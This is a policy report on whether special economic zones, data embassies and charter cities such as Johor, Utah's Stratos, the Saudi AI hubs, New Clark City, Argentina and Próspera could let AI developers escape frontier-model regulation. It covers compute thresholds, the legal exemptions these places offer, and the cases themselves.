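# Special economic zones and charter cities as sites for frontier AI computing

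## What are special economic zones, charter cities and frontier compute?

A special economic zone is an area of a country where the state applies different tax, customs or business rules than it does elsewhere. Modern zones appeared in the 1960s beside seaports and airports, mostly to attract factories and warehouses. Banks and technology companies came later, and some governments now use zones to attract data centers. The most capable AI models are developed in very large data centers, and a few governments have begun to regulate the companies that develop these models. Whether a company could avoid that regulation by putting such a data center in a zone depends on what a zone can legally exempt it from and what developing a leading model physically involves.

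### How a state makes a zone

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by the United Nations body for trade and development, counted 5,383 zones in 147 economies, 2,543 of them in China. It defines a zone as a clearly marked area with infrastructure support and rules distinct from those in the rest of the economy. An ordinary industrial park does not qualify, because its tenants follow the same laws as everyone outside it. Most zones are small, about one square kilometer on average, although China's original ones are the size of provinces.

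A free zone is a trade zone that the state treats as a separate customs territory, so goods can arrive, be stored and leave again without duty. Official names don't reliably follow this definition. The United Arab Emirates, for example, uses "financial free zone" for districts with their own commercial law, which have little to do with customs.

Creating a zone requires a statute, a boundary and an authority to run it. Under the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 Concerning Financial Free Zones* (2004), a federal decree creates each financial zone and the Cabinet sets its area and location. The zone then becomes a separate legal body with a board, and the emirate around it may pass the legislation its business needs. According to the DIFC Courts, the judicial arm of the Dubai International Financial Centre, the country had to amend Article 121 of its constitution, which divides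 powers between the federation and the emirates, before it could pass this law. Many private companies build, own and manage zones, but every zone starts with a government act because only a state can suspend its own rules.

A charter city is a more ambitious version of a special economic zone. It is a new city whose founding document gives it much of its own civil and commercial law, and often its own regulators and courts. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt. The Dubai centre also has its own commercial law and courts, but it is a business district inside an existing city and was not set up to have its own general government.

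### What a zone can waive, and what it cannot

Exemptions form a rough ladder, from the kind that most zones have to the kind that very few have.

The most basic zones offer *customs* relief. In the United States, a federal board oversees foreign-trade zones under a 1934 act, and UNCTAD lists 262 of them. Companies can bring foreign goods into these zones and pay no duty unless the goods enter the domestic market.

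China had 156 high-tech development zones at the end of 2017. They offer companies two years free of corporate income tax and then a reduced rate of 15 percent.

*Permits and labor* rules are the middle level. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) described Dubai's free zones as havens for companies that wanted to avoid two national requirements of the time: 51 percent local ownership and kafala, the sponsorship system that ties a foreign worker's right to stay to a particular employer.

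*Civil and commercial law* is a much bigger concession. English common law applies directly in Abu Dhabi Global Market, another financial zone (Chambers, *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025 Comparisons*, 2025). Two companies disputing a lease there argue from English precedent rather than the Emirati civil code.

*Courts* are the top rung, and the Dubai centre has reached it: its own judges hear its civil and commercial cases.

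The order is only approximate. A financial district has little use for customs relief, and a free zone next to a port may never need its own contract law. Zones can also be more lenient in practice than their formal exemptions suggest. UNCTAD found that health and safety standards inside zones often differed from those outside, even where the same national rules applied, because officials enforced the rules less to avoid disrupting businesses there. A company looking for lenient treatment may care more about how often inspectors visit than about the wording of the law.

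The host state's constitution, criminal law and treaties normally still apply in a zone. The Emirati statute, for example, exempts financial zones from federal civil and commercial law, but all other federal laws still apply, including the law against money laundering. A zone may not do anything that would put the country in breach of an international agreement, and federal authorities may inspect zones and report their findings to the Cabinet. A state can go further by amending its constitution, as the Emirates did, but not by passing an ordinary zone statute.

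A zone also cannot remove another country's law, because a host state can waive only its own rules. New York's law on advanced AI, for instance, covers any such model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly within the state, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes. A model developed in a Dubai data center would fall under it once the developer offered it in New York. But officials may be unable to enter a facility in a zone even when their law applies to the company there. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state's rules for computing facilities abroad can be hard to enforce, and that other states may contest them.

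### Chips, training runs and FLOP

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to develop the most capable models of the day. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once. A cluster links thousands or hundreds of thousands of them to work on one job.

A training run produces a model. The cluster processes an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, such as which word comes next. A large training run occupies a cluster for months. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model, and it continues for as long as the model has users.

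The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it performs, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. This equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which describes how fast a chip works.

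Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, an article first published in the New York Times. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Together, these figures imply that each chip performed roughly 100 trillion useful operations per second. Nvidia's later H100 is about three times as fast, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need some 40,000 H100s over the same period.

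The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer and year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Bhatia |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Bhatia |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Bhatia |
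| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 2026 | almost 10^27 | Bhatia |

Some of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 mainly on the likely size of earlier Anthropic models, and gave a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Electricity is the other common measure of a company's computing. Operators describe a data center by the power it draws, in megawatts (millions of watts) or, for the largest, gigawatts (billions). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The total includes both training and inference.

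### The 10^26 threshold

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why they chose compute, the number of operations used in training. Regulating by capability would be more direct, but a model's capabilities are often unknown until training ends, whereas a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be when planning it. Lawmakers therefore use compute as a proxy for capability and risk, which also lets smaller developers avoid the paperwork.

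The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, but three states have written it into law. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York adopted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). All three states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

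Other jurisdictions set different compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and lets the European AI Office add smaller models that it considers dangerous. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also contains a compute threshold, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticizes as a blunt instrument.

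In May 2026 CSIS found only three models in Epoch AI's data above the American threshold of 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI dates the first crossing to Grok 3 in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run will be one twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later. Legislators can raise the threshold, and the state laws provide for regular review of their definitions. Unless they raise it, the rules will cover many more companies, and more companies will have a reason to consider where they train their models.

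### Three reasons to move a data center

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or its legal form, to another jurisdiction to avoid a rule. It differs from avoiding a rule while staying in the same jurisdiction. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will escape some of the law's duties by keeping their training runs just under 10^26 FLOP or arranging their business to stay under the revenue threshold.

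Companies also move for reasons other than avoiding AI rules. The most ordinary is **cheaper or faster building**. A data center needs land, construction permits and a lot of electricity, and in the United States it now brings political trouble as well. VandeHei (2026), in *The data center era that's reshaping America*, ranks data centers as the country's leading source of both new investment and political volatility. A government can attract developers by promising a site, a power connection and quick approval, and it needs only the lower rungs of the ladder to do so. The developer needs duty-free imports, a tax holiday and a single permit office. It has little need for English contract law and none for an exemption from AI rules.

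**Access to chips** is a separate motive. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted in 2024 that if Washington also stopped American cloud companies from renting chips to Chinese developers, those developers would be left with domestic computing and possibly data centers in sympathetic countries. Smuggling serves the same motive by bringing the chips to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth arrived through Malaysia. Either route can involve regulatory arbitrage or lawbreaking, but export controls determine who may have the hardware rather than how developers should train models safely.

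The remaining motive is **escape from rules on AI itself**, such as duties to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or submit to an audit. Today these duties look too light to justify moving a cluster worth billions of dollars. California's law, for example, caps fines at $1 million per violation. Stricter rules would strengthen the motive, because a developer that expected its training run to be stopped would gain far more from moving than one that only had to file a report. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside AI companies.

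One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what change would make the developer move the project back home. If a quick grid connection would be enough, the developer left to build more cheaply or quickly. If an export licence would be enough, the developer left to get chips. The project counts as an attempt to avoid AI oversight only if the developer would return after the repeal of an AI law. The announcement of a new AI data center in a free zone is therefore weak evidence of such an attempt, since it fits the building motive at least as well, and real projects often mix all three motives.

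Even a company that builds abroad purely for cheap power puts its chips on another state's territory, where its home regulator has no automatic right to inspect them. If its home country later adopts strict rules, the cluster will already be abroad.

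## Which zones host or court AI data centers, and what do they exempt them from?

Governments that want AI data centers mostly offer lower taxes and faster permits. A few have also offered another country's law, a long lease to a foreign government, or a promise to leave AI unregulated. Five cases cover that range: a zone on Malaysia's border with Singapore, American zones such as one in Utah, a draft Saudi law, a planned industrial hub in the Philippines, and Argentina as a whole. None of them currently exempts a developer from an AI safety law. Argentina comes closest, because its president has promised not to write one.

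### Johor: low taxes beside Singapore

On January 7, 2025, Malaysia and Singapore signed an agreement creating the Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone in Johor, Malaysia's southernmost state, which two short crossings connect to Singapore. According to the law firm Reed Smith, eligible companies there pay 5 percent corporate tax for up to 15 years, and eligible employees pay a flat 15 percent on their earnings for 10 years. Malaysia's standard corporate rate is 24 percent. The zone is also meant to offer faster approvals in chosen industries, including data centers, and easier passage for goods and people at the border.

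Geography probably matters more than the tax rate. Singapore has little spare land, while Johor has cheaper land and power, enough water for large cooling systems, and fiber links to Singapore's undersea cables. A cloud company can keep its engineers and customers in Singapore and put its servers in Johor. Operators were already doing this before 2025, so the zone's tax breaks go to a building boom that was already under way.

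Reed Smith points to data center projects planned in several industrial parks, including Sedenak Tech Park (745 acres) and Nusajaya Tech Park (509 acres). The firm, which advises investors in such projects, is optimistic about them but warns that tariffs and shortages could raise the price of servers and chips. A park's acreage is a poor measure of its computing capacity, since the park may also contain warehouses or empty plots.

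The zone's legal concession covers only taxes, customs and the speed of permits, and would not exempt a data center from a Malaysian AI law. Chinese companies also rent computing in Malaysia, but because of American export controls rather than the zone's rules.

### American zones: faster power and fewer local vetoes

In the United States, the main constraints are electricity and permission to build. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the federal government choose regions where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. Each cluster would use more than two and a half times as much power as all the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

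Fist's case for zones starts with delays. More than 70 percent of the energy projects waiting to connect to the American grid drop out because of the long wait, and a new transmission line takes ten years on average. Training clusters don't need to be near their users, so the government could put them wherever building is easiest, such as on federal land, where local authorities have little control, or at retired coal plants that already have power lines. If it concentrated on a few places, fewer officials and landowners would have to agree.

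Inside the zones, the president would use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry in the interest of national security. The act would let the government move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues, lend money for new kinds of power plants, and shorten or waive environmental reviews.

In return, companies would have to accept security requirements strong enough to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing or sabotaging their models. The government would screen staff, protect chip shipments and run a team that tries to break into the data centers. Fist's proposal treats weak security as a market failure because a developer that spends heavily on protection may fall behind rivals that don't. Every developer in the zone would have to meet the security requirements to get power quickly.

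Companies would be exempt from some environmental law but accept more supervision of their AI work, which would make the zone close to the opposite of a haven. It would also differ from the proposed "Freedom Cities", new towns on federal land with lighter regulation. The bargain works only if the zone is much better than the alternatives. A developer that can get power and permits from a state government without the security conditions has little reason to accept them.

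#### Utah's Stratos project

Utah's legislature created the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) in 2007 to support development around military bases. Byron describes how it works in *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready*, a hostile but detailed commentary. Once MIDA designates a project area, it takes over land-use decisions and permits there. The area must include some military land, but it can also include private land if the owners and the local government agree. The governor appoints five of MIDA's seven voting board members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each.

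On April 24, 2026, the board approved the Stratos Project Area in Box Elder County, north of Salt Lake City. The area covers about 40,000 acres of private land, according to draft minutes (MIDA, 2026), and another 1,200 acres of military and state land, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center in Utah*. The developer, O'Leary Digital, is led by the investor Kevin O'Leary and plans to generate up to 9 gigawatts on site, more than twice Utah's average electricity use.

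Stratos gets its own land-use code and lower taxes. The developer acquires vested rights under MIDA's code, which protect it from later rule changes. MIDA may charge an energy tax of up to 6 percent but set the rate for the data center at 0.5 percent to compete with other states. At that rate, the tax on $100 million of electricity is $500,000 rather than $6 million. According to Byron, the development agreement also returns 80 percent of real property taxes to the developer and removes the tax on equipment, including servers. The equipment exemption may be worth more than the rest, because chips make up so much of the cost of an AI data center.

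The county has lost most of its power to refuse. Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* describes it as having gone from a regulator with a zoning veto to a negotiating partner. The county still had to consent to the project area, which its commissioners did on May 4. In return, it was promised at least $30 million a year in the first phase and about $108 million at full size, according to MIDA's minutes, and it gets to recommend most members of the committee that reviews building plans.

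State environmental law still applies. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* lists air, drinking water, wastewater and water-rights reviews that the developer must pass before building. These reviews can delay a project. The applicant withdrew its first water-rights request in May and was still preparing a new one in October. MIDA also cannot set aside an AI law, because it is a state agency and the legislature that created it can bind it. The conditions in its minutes concern matters such as noise, traffic and night lighting, not the models a tenant might train.

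The military justification is weak so far. News From The States, a network of state news sites, reports that Utah's economic development office referred the project to MIDA in January after "recognizing the military use" of such a large data center. The governor's office says the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find sites for independent power and computing. Byron found no defense tenant, contract or formal military requirement in the public documents.

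*Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights* (Martin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents sued over the project in June. Another group tried to force a referendum, but the county rejected its petitions. According to Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word*, the referendum case depends on whether the county's consent was "irrevocable" under state law and whether the commissioners' votes were administrative decisions, which voters generally cannot overturn. Also in June, Republican primary voters ousted Stuart Adams, the state senate president and chair of MIDA's board. KSL's *Data center fallout upends Utah politics, ousting Senate president* (2026) connects his defeat to the dispute.

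By October 1, three lawsuits were pending and the project was in what its chief executive called "pre-development", according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The developer now limits the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts, which would be about four-fifths of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, but this phase is still only planned. In May, Data Center Frontier's *Utah's Wonder Valley and the Industrialization of AI Infrastructure* reported that no large cloud company had signed up as a tenant.

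#### AI Now's objections

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants states to refuse such arrangements altogether. In *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"*, it argues that the zones lack ways for communities to hold companies to account and that residents rarely receive the benefits. It also notes that AI companies themselves are pitching the idea, citing OpenAI's 2024 proposal for "AI economic zones" with faster permits.

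Its evidence is indirect. For the claim about benefits, it cites a collection of resources on Opportunity Zones, a federal program that gives tax breaks to investors in poor areas. Those zones don't replace a county's building code or host 9-gigawatt power plants. Stratos is a better test, and it supports the complaint about accountability, because an appointed board made the main decision and residents are in court over whether they may vote on it. The complaint about benefits is harder to judge. The governor's office forecasts 2,000 permanent jobs, and $108 million a year is a lot for a county of about 65,000 people. But the county will have to pay for more policing and firefighting, and it will receive the full $108 million only if O'Leary Digital finds tenants and builds the whole campus.

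AI Now's objections concern taxes and local democracy. A zone could meet both objections by giving residents a fair share of the revenue and a vote, and still host a model that nobody had tested for safety.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law: a data center under foreign law

A **data embassy** is a data center in one country that is subject, by agreement, wholly or partly to another country's law. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under an agreement the two governments signed in June 2017. Estonia runs most of its public services online and suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, so it wanted copies of essential records, such as the population and land registers, to survive an attack or occupation at home. The copies are in a Luxembourg government data center, but Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter the Estonian premises, as police do to enter an embassy. The arrangement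 protects a state's own records and was not designed for commercial customers.

Saudi Arabia has proposed opening a similar arrangement to companies. *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, an article by the international law firm Pinsent Masons, outlines the draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft describes three kinds of hub, each of which would be a data center or a clearly separated part of one.

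A *private hub* is the closest to Estonia's. A foreign government would have exclusive use of it for its own data and services. A treaty with Saudi Arabia would set out the immunities of the staff, premises, communications, data and equipment.

In an *extended hub*, a foreign company would run a data center in Saudi Arabia under the law of its home country. This also requires a treaty. Saudi Arabia would in effect rely on the foreign government for supervision, because that government would have to guarantee that the company followed its home country's law and international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity.

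A *virtual hub* would let a cloud provider choose which foreign country's law governs the content a customer stores and processes, as long as the customer is domiciled or incorporated in that country. That country's courts and authorities would then have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. If a German hospital group rented servers in Riyadh, for example, German courts would handle a dispute over its patient records.

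The draft sets Saudi law aside so that another country's law can apply to a data center. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that European companies could use the hubs to work in Saudi Arabia under the EU's own rules, including the AI Act. An American developer that trained a model in a virtual hub would likewise be under American law, so it might gain cheap power or a quick building permit but no relief from AI rules at home.

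The restriction to the customer's own country may be easy to get around. A developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with no AI rules and make it the cloud provider's customer, so that the subsidiary's law would apply in Riyadh. This would work only if Saudi officials tolerated it. Under the draft, they could act if they reasonably believed that hosting the content could harm the Kingdom or another state, and the Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty.

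After a termination, the hub's protections would last another 120 days, or any longer period set in the notice, to give customers time to move. A developer could finish a training run as long as GPT-4's in that time, but would need another site for the next one. A company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a building would probably want a stronger guarantee.

Even with jurisdiction over the data, foreign inspectors would need the operator or the Saudi government to let them into the building. If a private hub's premises were immune, Saudi inspectors would be shut out too, and only the guest government would have access. Oversight might be good if that government were strict, but there might be none if it owned the data center and wanted a powerful model quickly.

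The public consultation on the law closed on May 14, 2025, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has since enacted it. Saudi Arabia is competing to host AI data centers with neighboring Abu Dhabi, which is building its own large AI campus.

### New Clark City: a lease without agreed terms

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to move AI supply chains into countries the US government trusts. Its declaration covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, and the Philippines joined in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, argues that Pax Silica is already a form of AI governance, because deciding who supplies chips and energy shapes who can build AI long before a regulator examines a model.

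The Philippine part of the plan is a 4,000-acre "economic security zone" at New Clark City, north of Manila and near the former American air base at Clark. It would be the first physical site under Pax Silica. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the state-owned Bases Conversion and Development Authority, expects about $10 billion in initial investment. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease*, that Manila was considering a lease of up to 99 years to the United States.

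What the lease would exempt companies from depends on whose law would apply, which the two governments have not publicly settled. A lease normally transfers the use of land but not legal authority over it, so if a foreign government rents an office building in Manila, its tenants there must still obey Philippine law. A treaty can provide otherwise. The 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay, for instance, gave the United States complete jurisdiction and control while recognizing Cuba's ultimate sovereignty.

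An ordinary lease would leave a New Clark City data center under Philippine law, including any AI law the country passed. A treaty like the Guantánamo lease would put it under American authority. That might trouble Filipinos a great deal, but it would give American regulators more power over a cluster there than over one in Johor or Riyadh. The site would become a regulatory haven only if an agreement set aside Philippine law and put nothing in its place, and neither government has proposed such an agreement.

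Frontier training may not be the hub's main purpose either. Officials describe an industrial center for the whole AI supply chain, and the public debate is as much about chip factories and mineral processing as about data centers. CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a brief from an environmental group, warns that these industries would take farmland and ancestral land, strain water supplies and leave most of the profit with foreign companies. It notes that the development authority's own studies found New Clark City ecologically sensitive. These are reasons for strict environmental rules in the zone whether or not anyone trains a model there.

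The history of American bases in the Philippines adds to the suspicion. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept the bases in the country, and Clark had been one of the most important. *'Make Pax Silica deal public'* (Rosete, 2026) reported that opponents want the government to publish every provision on territorial control, legal jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions, taxes and security.

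President Trump visited Manila in mid-November 2026 amid large protests. Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests around the summit, including those of journalists, and the country's human rights commission said police initially kept its investigators from seeing the detainees. The visit produced a separate partnership on cloud computing but no agreement on the hub. *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that President Marcos defended the project and stressed that his government had signed nothing. Philippine trade officials still hope to agree on a framework by the end of the year. Smith wants them to publish the draft first so that people can comment on it usefully.

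### Argentina: a promise not to regulate

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, makes the most direct appeal to developers who dislike AI rules. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," he told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in October 2026. According to *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, he presents this as an advantage over the European Union and the growing number of American states with AI laws.

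Milei promises that his government will not create any rules, rather than exempting developers from existing ones as a zone does. His promise applies throughout Argentina and requires no special status, but developers get nothing in writing. Argentina holds national elections in 2027, and a large data center ordered today might not be finished when the next president takes office.

He has also proposed "nonhuman corporations" that AI agents would run without humans. Company law normally relies on human directors whom a court can hold responsible, so this would be a bigger legal experiment than any tax cut. But the proposal concerns what AI systems may do once they exist, and a developer can train a model through an ordinary company.

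#### The tax bill

The concrete part of Milei's offer is an investment bill known as the Súper RIGI. It would cut corporate income tax from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other industries new to the country. According to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026), companies could also deduct 60 percent of an investment from taxable profit in the first year and 20 percent in each of the next two, and carry losses forward without a time limit. The loss rule suits a business that spends billions before it earns anything.

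The bill also guarantees about 30 years of stability. This clause could matter more for AI oversight than the tax rate. If the final wording covers new regulation as well as taxes, a later government that wanted safety rules might have to exempt existing data centers or compensate their owners. That would give a president's informal promise some legal force.

Passing the bill has been slow:

- In June 2026 the lower house approved it by 130 votes to 106, with 7 abstentions, according to Los Andes' *El Súper RIGI ya tiene media sanción*.
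- In early September four senators from parties allied with the government refused to sign the committee report. They wanted investors to give priority to Argentine suppliers, as Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI* (2026) reported.
- The government then accepted a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data centers have their own electrical substations, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026), but still lacked the signatures it needed.
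- On December 4 the bill was before the Senate in amended form. Balza (2026), in *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre*, explains that the changes will send it back to the lower house for final approval, and that the house plans to take it up on December 17.

None of the senators' reported demands was about AI safety. Critics outside the Senate have focused on resources. iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026) objects that the bill gives data centers tax exemptions and priority access to strategic resources without conditions. The incentives don't require companies to disclose how much energy and water they use. In Utah, by contrast, the Stratos developer says it will report its water withdrawals every year under a new state law. Companies in Argentina also don't have to reserve any computing for local use,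 and an Argentine environmental researcher told the Associated Press that OpenAI and others would export the computing to wherever they needed it.

#### Projects without customers

Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data center in Patagonia, Argentina's cold and windy south. It hopes to lease the site to large technology companies but has no customer yet. Pampa Energía, one of the country's largest power companies, has offered gas-fired electricity for a data center near the Vaca Muerta shale field and is looking for someone to build it. Government records show visits from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and a request for talks from Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's main campus in Texas. Such meetings take little effort from a company, and Argentina still trails its neighbors in the competition for data centers.

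The investors' reasons for choosing Patagonia have little to do with AI law. Green Capital's head of international development told ABC News that the company compared sites around the world and Patagonia came first in every category. She said the problem in America and Europe was the fight over who gets electricity. A quick grid connection in Texas or Poland would probably do more to bring a project back to America or Europe than repealing California's AI law. Milei's promise might still attract developers if other countries' rules became much stricter, but for now it is secondary to Patagonia's wind, gas and empty land.

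### What each offer covers

Johor waives the least law of the five places, and it is also the one where data centers have been going up. It offers a lower tax rate and a faster queue. The more ambitious offers elsewhere still need a tenant, a signature or a vote. Five cases can't prove that more ambitious legal offers slow construction, and Johor had the advantage of bordering Singapore. But a tax cut is easy to grant and easy for an investor to value, while foreign jurisdiction or a 99-year lease takes years to negotiate and gives opponents something to organize against.

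| Place | Legal instrument and latest status | What it exempts companies from | Motive it mainly serves | Freedom from AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor–Singapore zone | Agreement signed January 2025; data center projects under way | Most corporate tax; some permit delays | Cheaper, faster building | No |
| Special Compute Zones, United States | Think tank proposal | Parts of environmental review | Faster building | No; adds security duties |
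| Stratos, Utah | State authority's project area; pre-development in October 2026, with lawsuits pending | County zoning; most of the local energy tax | Faster, cheaper building | No |
| Saudi AI hubs | Draft law; consultation closed May 2025 | Some or all Saudi law, replaced by a foreign country's | Building abroad under familiar law | Only if the chosen country has no such rules |
| New Clark City, Philippines | Lease under discussion; nothing signed by late November 2026 | Not yet agreed | Secure supply chains for the United States and its partners | None proposed |
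| Argentina | President's promise; tax bill before the Senate in December 2026 | 10 percentage points of income tax, if the bill passes | Cheaper building, with some appeal to companies avoiding AI rules | In practice for now, but with no legal guarantee |

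## Can a charter city promise stable law for decades?

A state that exempts a zone from its laws can later reimpose them. If a company in Johor loses its tax break early, it pays more tax but keeps operating. A charter city has more to lose because its courts, contracts and business rules all depend on the exemption. Honduras has tested the charter city model further than any other country, and its dispute with Próspera shows how reliable a promise of stable law is after a change of government.

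### Romer's proposal and the problem of withdrawn exemptions

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land, write a charter for it and let people and companies move in if they liked the rules. His model was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British administration on the edge of China. Romer also wanted a foreign government to act as guarantor. Canada, for example, might appoint the judges and run the police in a new city in Central America. The host state would keep the land but could not easily change the rules.

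The guarantor was meant to stop the government from changing the terms after a company had invested. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a building in a zone and expects it to earn $150 million a year after running costs. Before construction, the government has a strong incentive to promise low taxes. Once the building is up, the government can impose a new tax of $100 million a year and the company will stay, since $50 million a year is better than nothing. But the company would not have built on those terms, and the next investor may not build. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern among oil and mining companies in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government can do the same with regulation, waiving a rule to attract a laboratory and reimposing it once the laboratory is too expensive to move.

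Investors will believe a government's promise only if it is hard or expensive to break. The government can write the promise into the constitution, sign a contract that entitles the investor to damages, or let foreign arbitrators decide disputes. Romer's proposed foreign guarantor would be a stronger commitment than any of these, but the host country would have to let another state's officials govern part of its territory. No foreign government took on that role in Honduras, which relied on the other methods instead.

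### The Honduran zones

In 2011, two years after a coup, the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" based on Romer's idea. Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. Romer left the project in September 2012, after the government made a deal with a developer without telling the oversight commission he was due to lead. The next month the Supreme Court struck the regions down as a violation of national sovereignty.

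Congress responded that December by removing four of the five constitutional judges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the zones. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and later that year passed an organic law for a new kind of zone, the ZEDE (Spanish initials for "employment and economic development zone"). The Supreme Court, with its new judges, upheld the ZEDEs in 2014.

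A ZEDE could have its own taxes, customs rules, labor law, courts and police, though Honduran criminal law still applied. A committee chosen by the executive approved each zone's rules. Honduras certified Próspera, on the island of Roatán, in December 2017. The company behind it, Honduras Próspera Inc., is incorporated in Delaware. Its backers include venture capital funds that Tercera Información links to the investor Peter Thiel and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

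Próspera's most unusual feature is that businesses in regulated industries choose their own regulation. They have three options:

- adopt the rules of one of a few dozen approved countries, most of them rich;
- write their own rules and ask the zone's council to approve them;
- work under the zone's common law, with no industry-specific regulation, as long as they carry liability insurance.

A clinic following Norwegian medical rules could therefore operate next door to one following a code it wrote itself. An AI developer could in principle propose its own safety code, a freedom that goes further than anything Johor, Utah or Riyadh offers. Under the common-law option, its insurer might be the strictest check on it. But an insurer cares about damage that somebody could sue over, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm would live far from Roatán and might never identify the developer.

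#### Where the 50 years come from

Honduras protected these arrangements in several ways. The zones were based on three articles of the constitution. Under the organic law, the old rules would remain in force after a repeal for the term of an investor's stability contract, with a minimum of ten years. Honduras Próspera signed such a contract with the government on March 9, 2021, and the two sides amended it that November, ten days before a presidential election.

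The company also relies on Honduras's investment treaty with Kuwait, which, on the company's reading, gives Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability. CAFTA-DR, the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, requires Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as those from other countries. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the full statement of its case, argues that American investors must therefore get 50 years too.

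### Repeal and annulment

Xiomara Castro won the 2021 election after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022, little more than 13 months after the government signed the stability contract, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the organic law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but a constitutional change needs a second vote in the next annual session, which Congress never completed. The existing zones therefore still had a constitutional basis but no statute governing how they worked.

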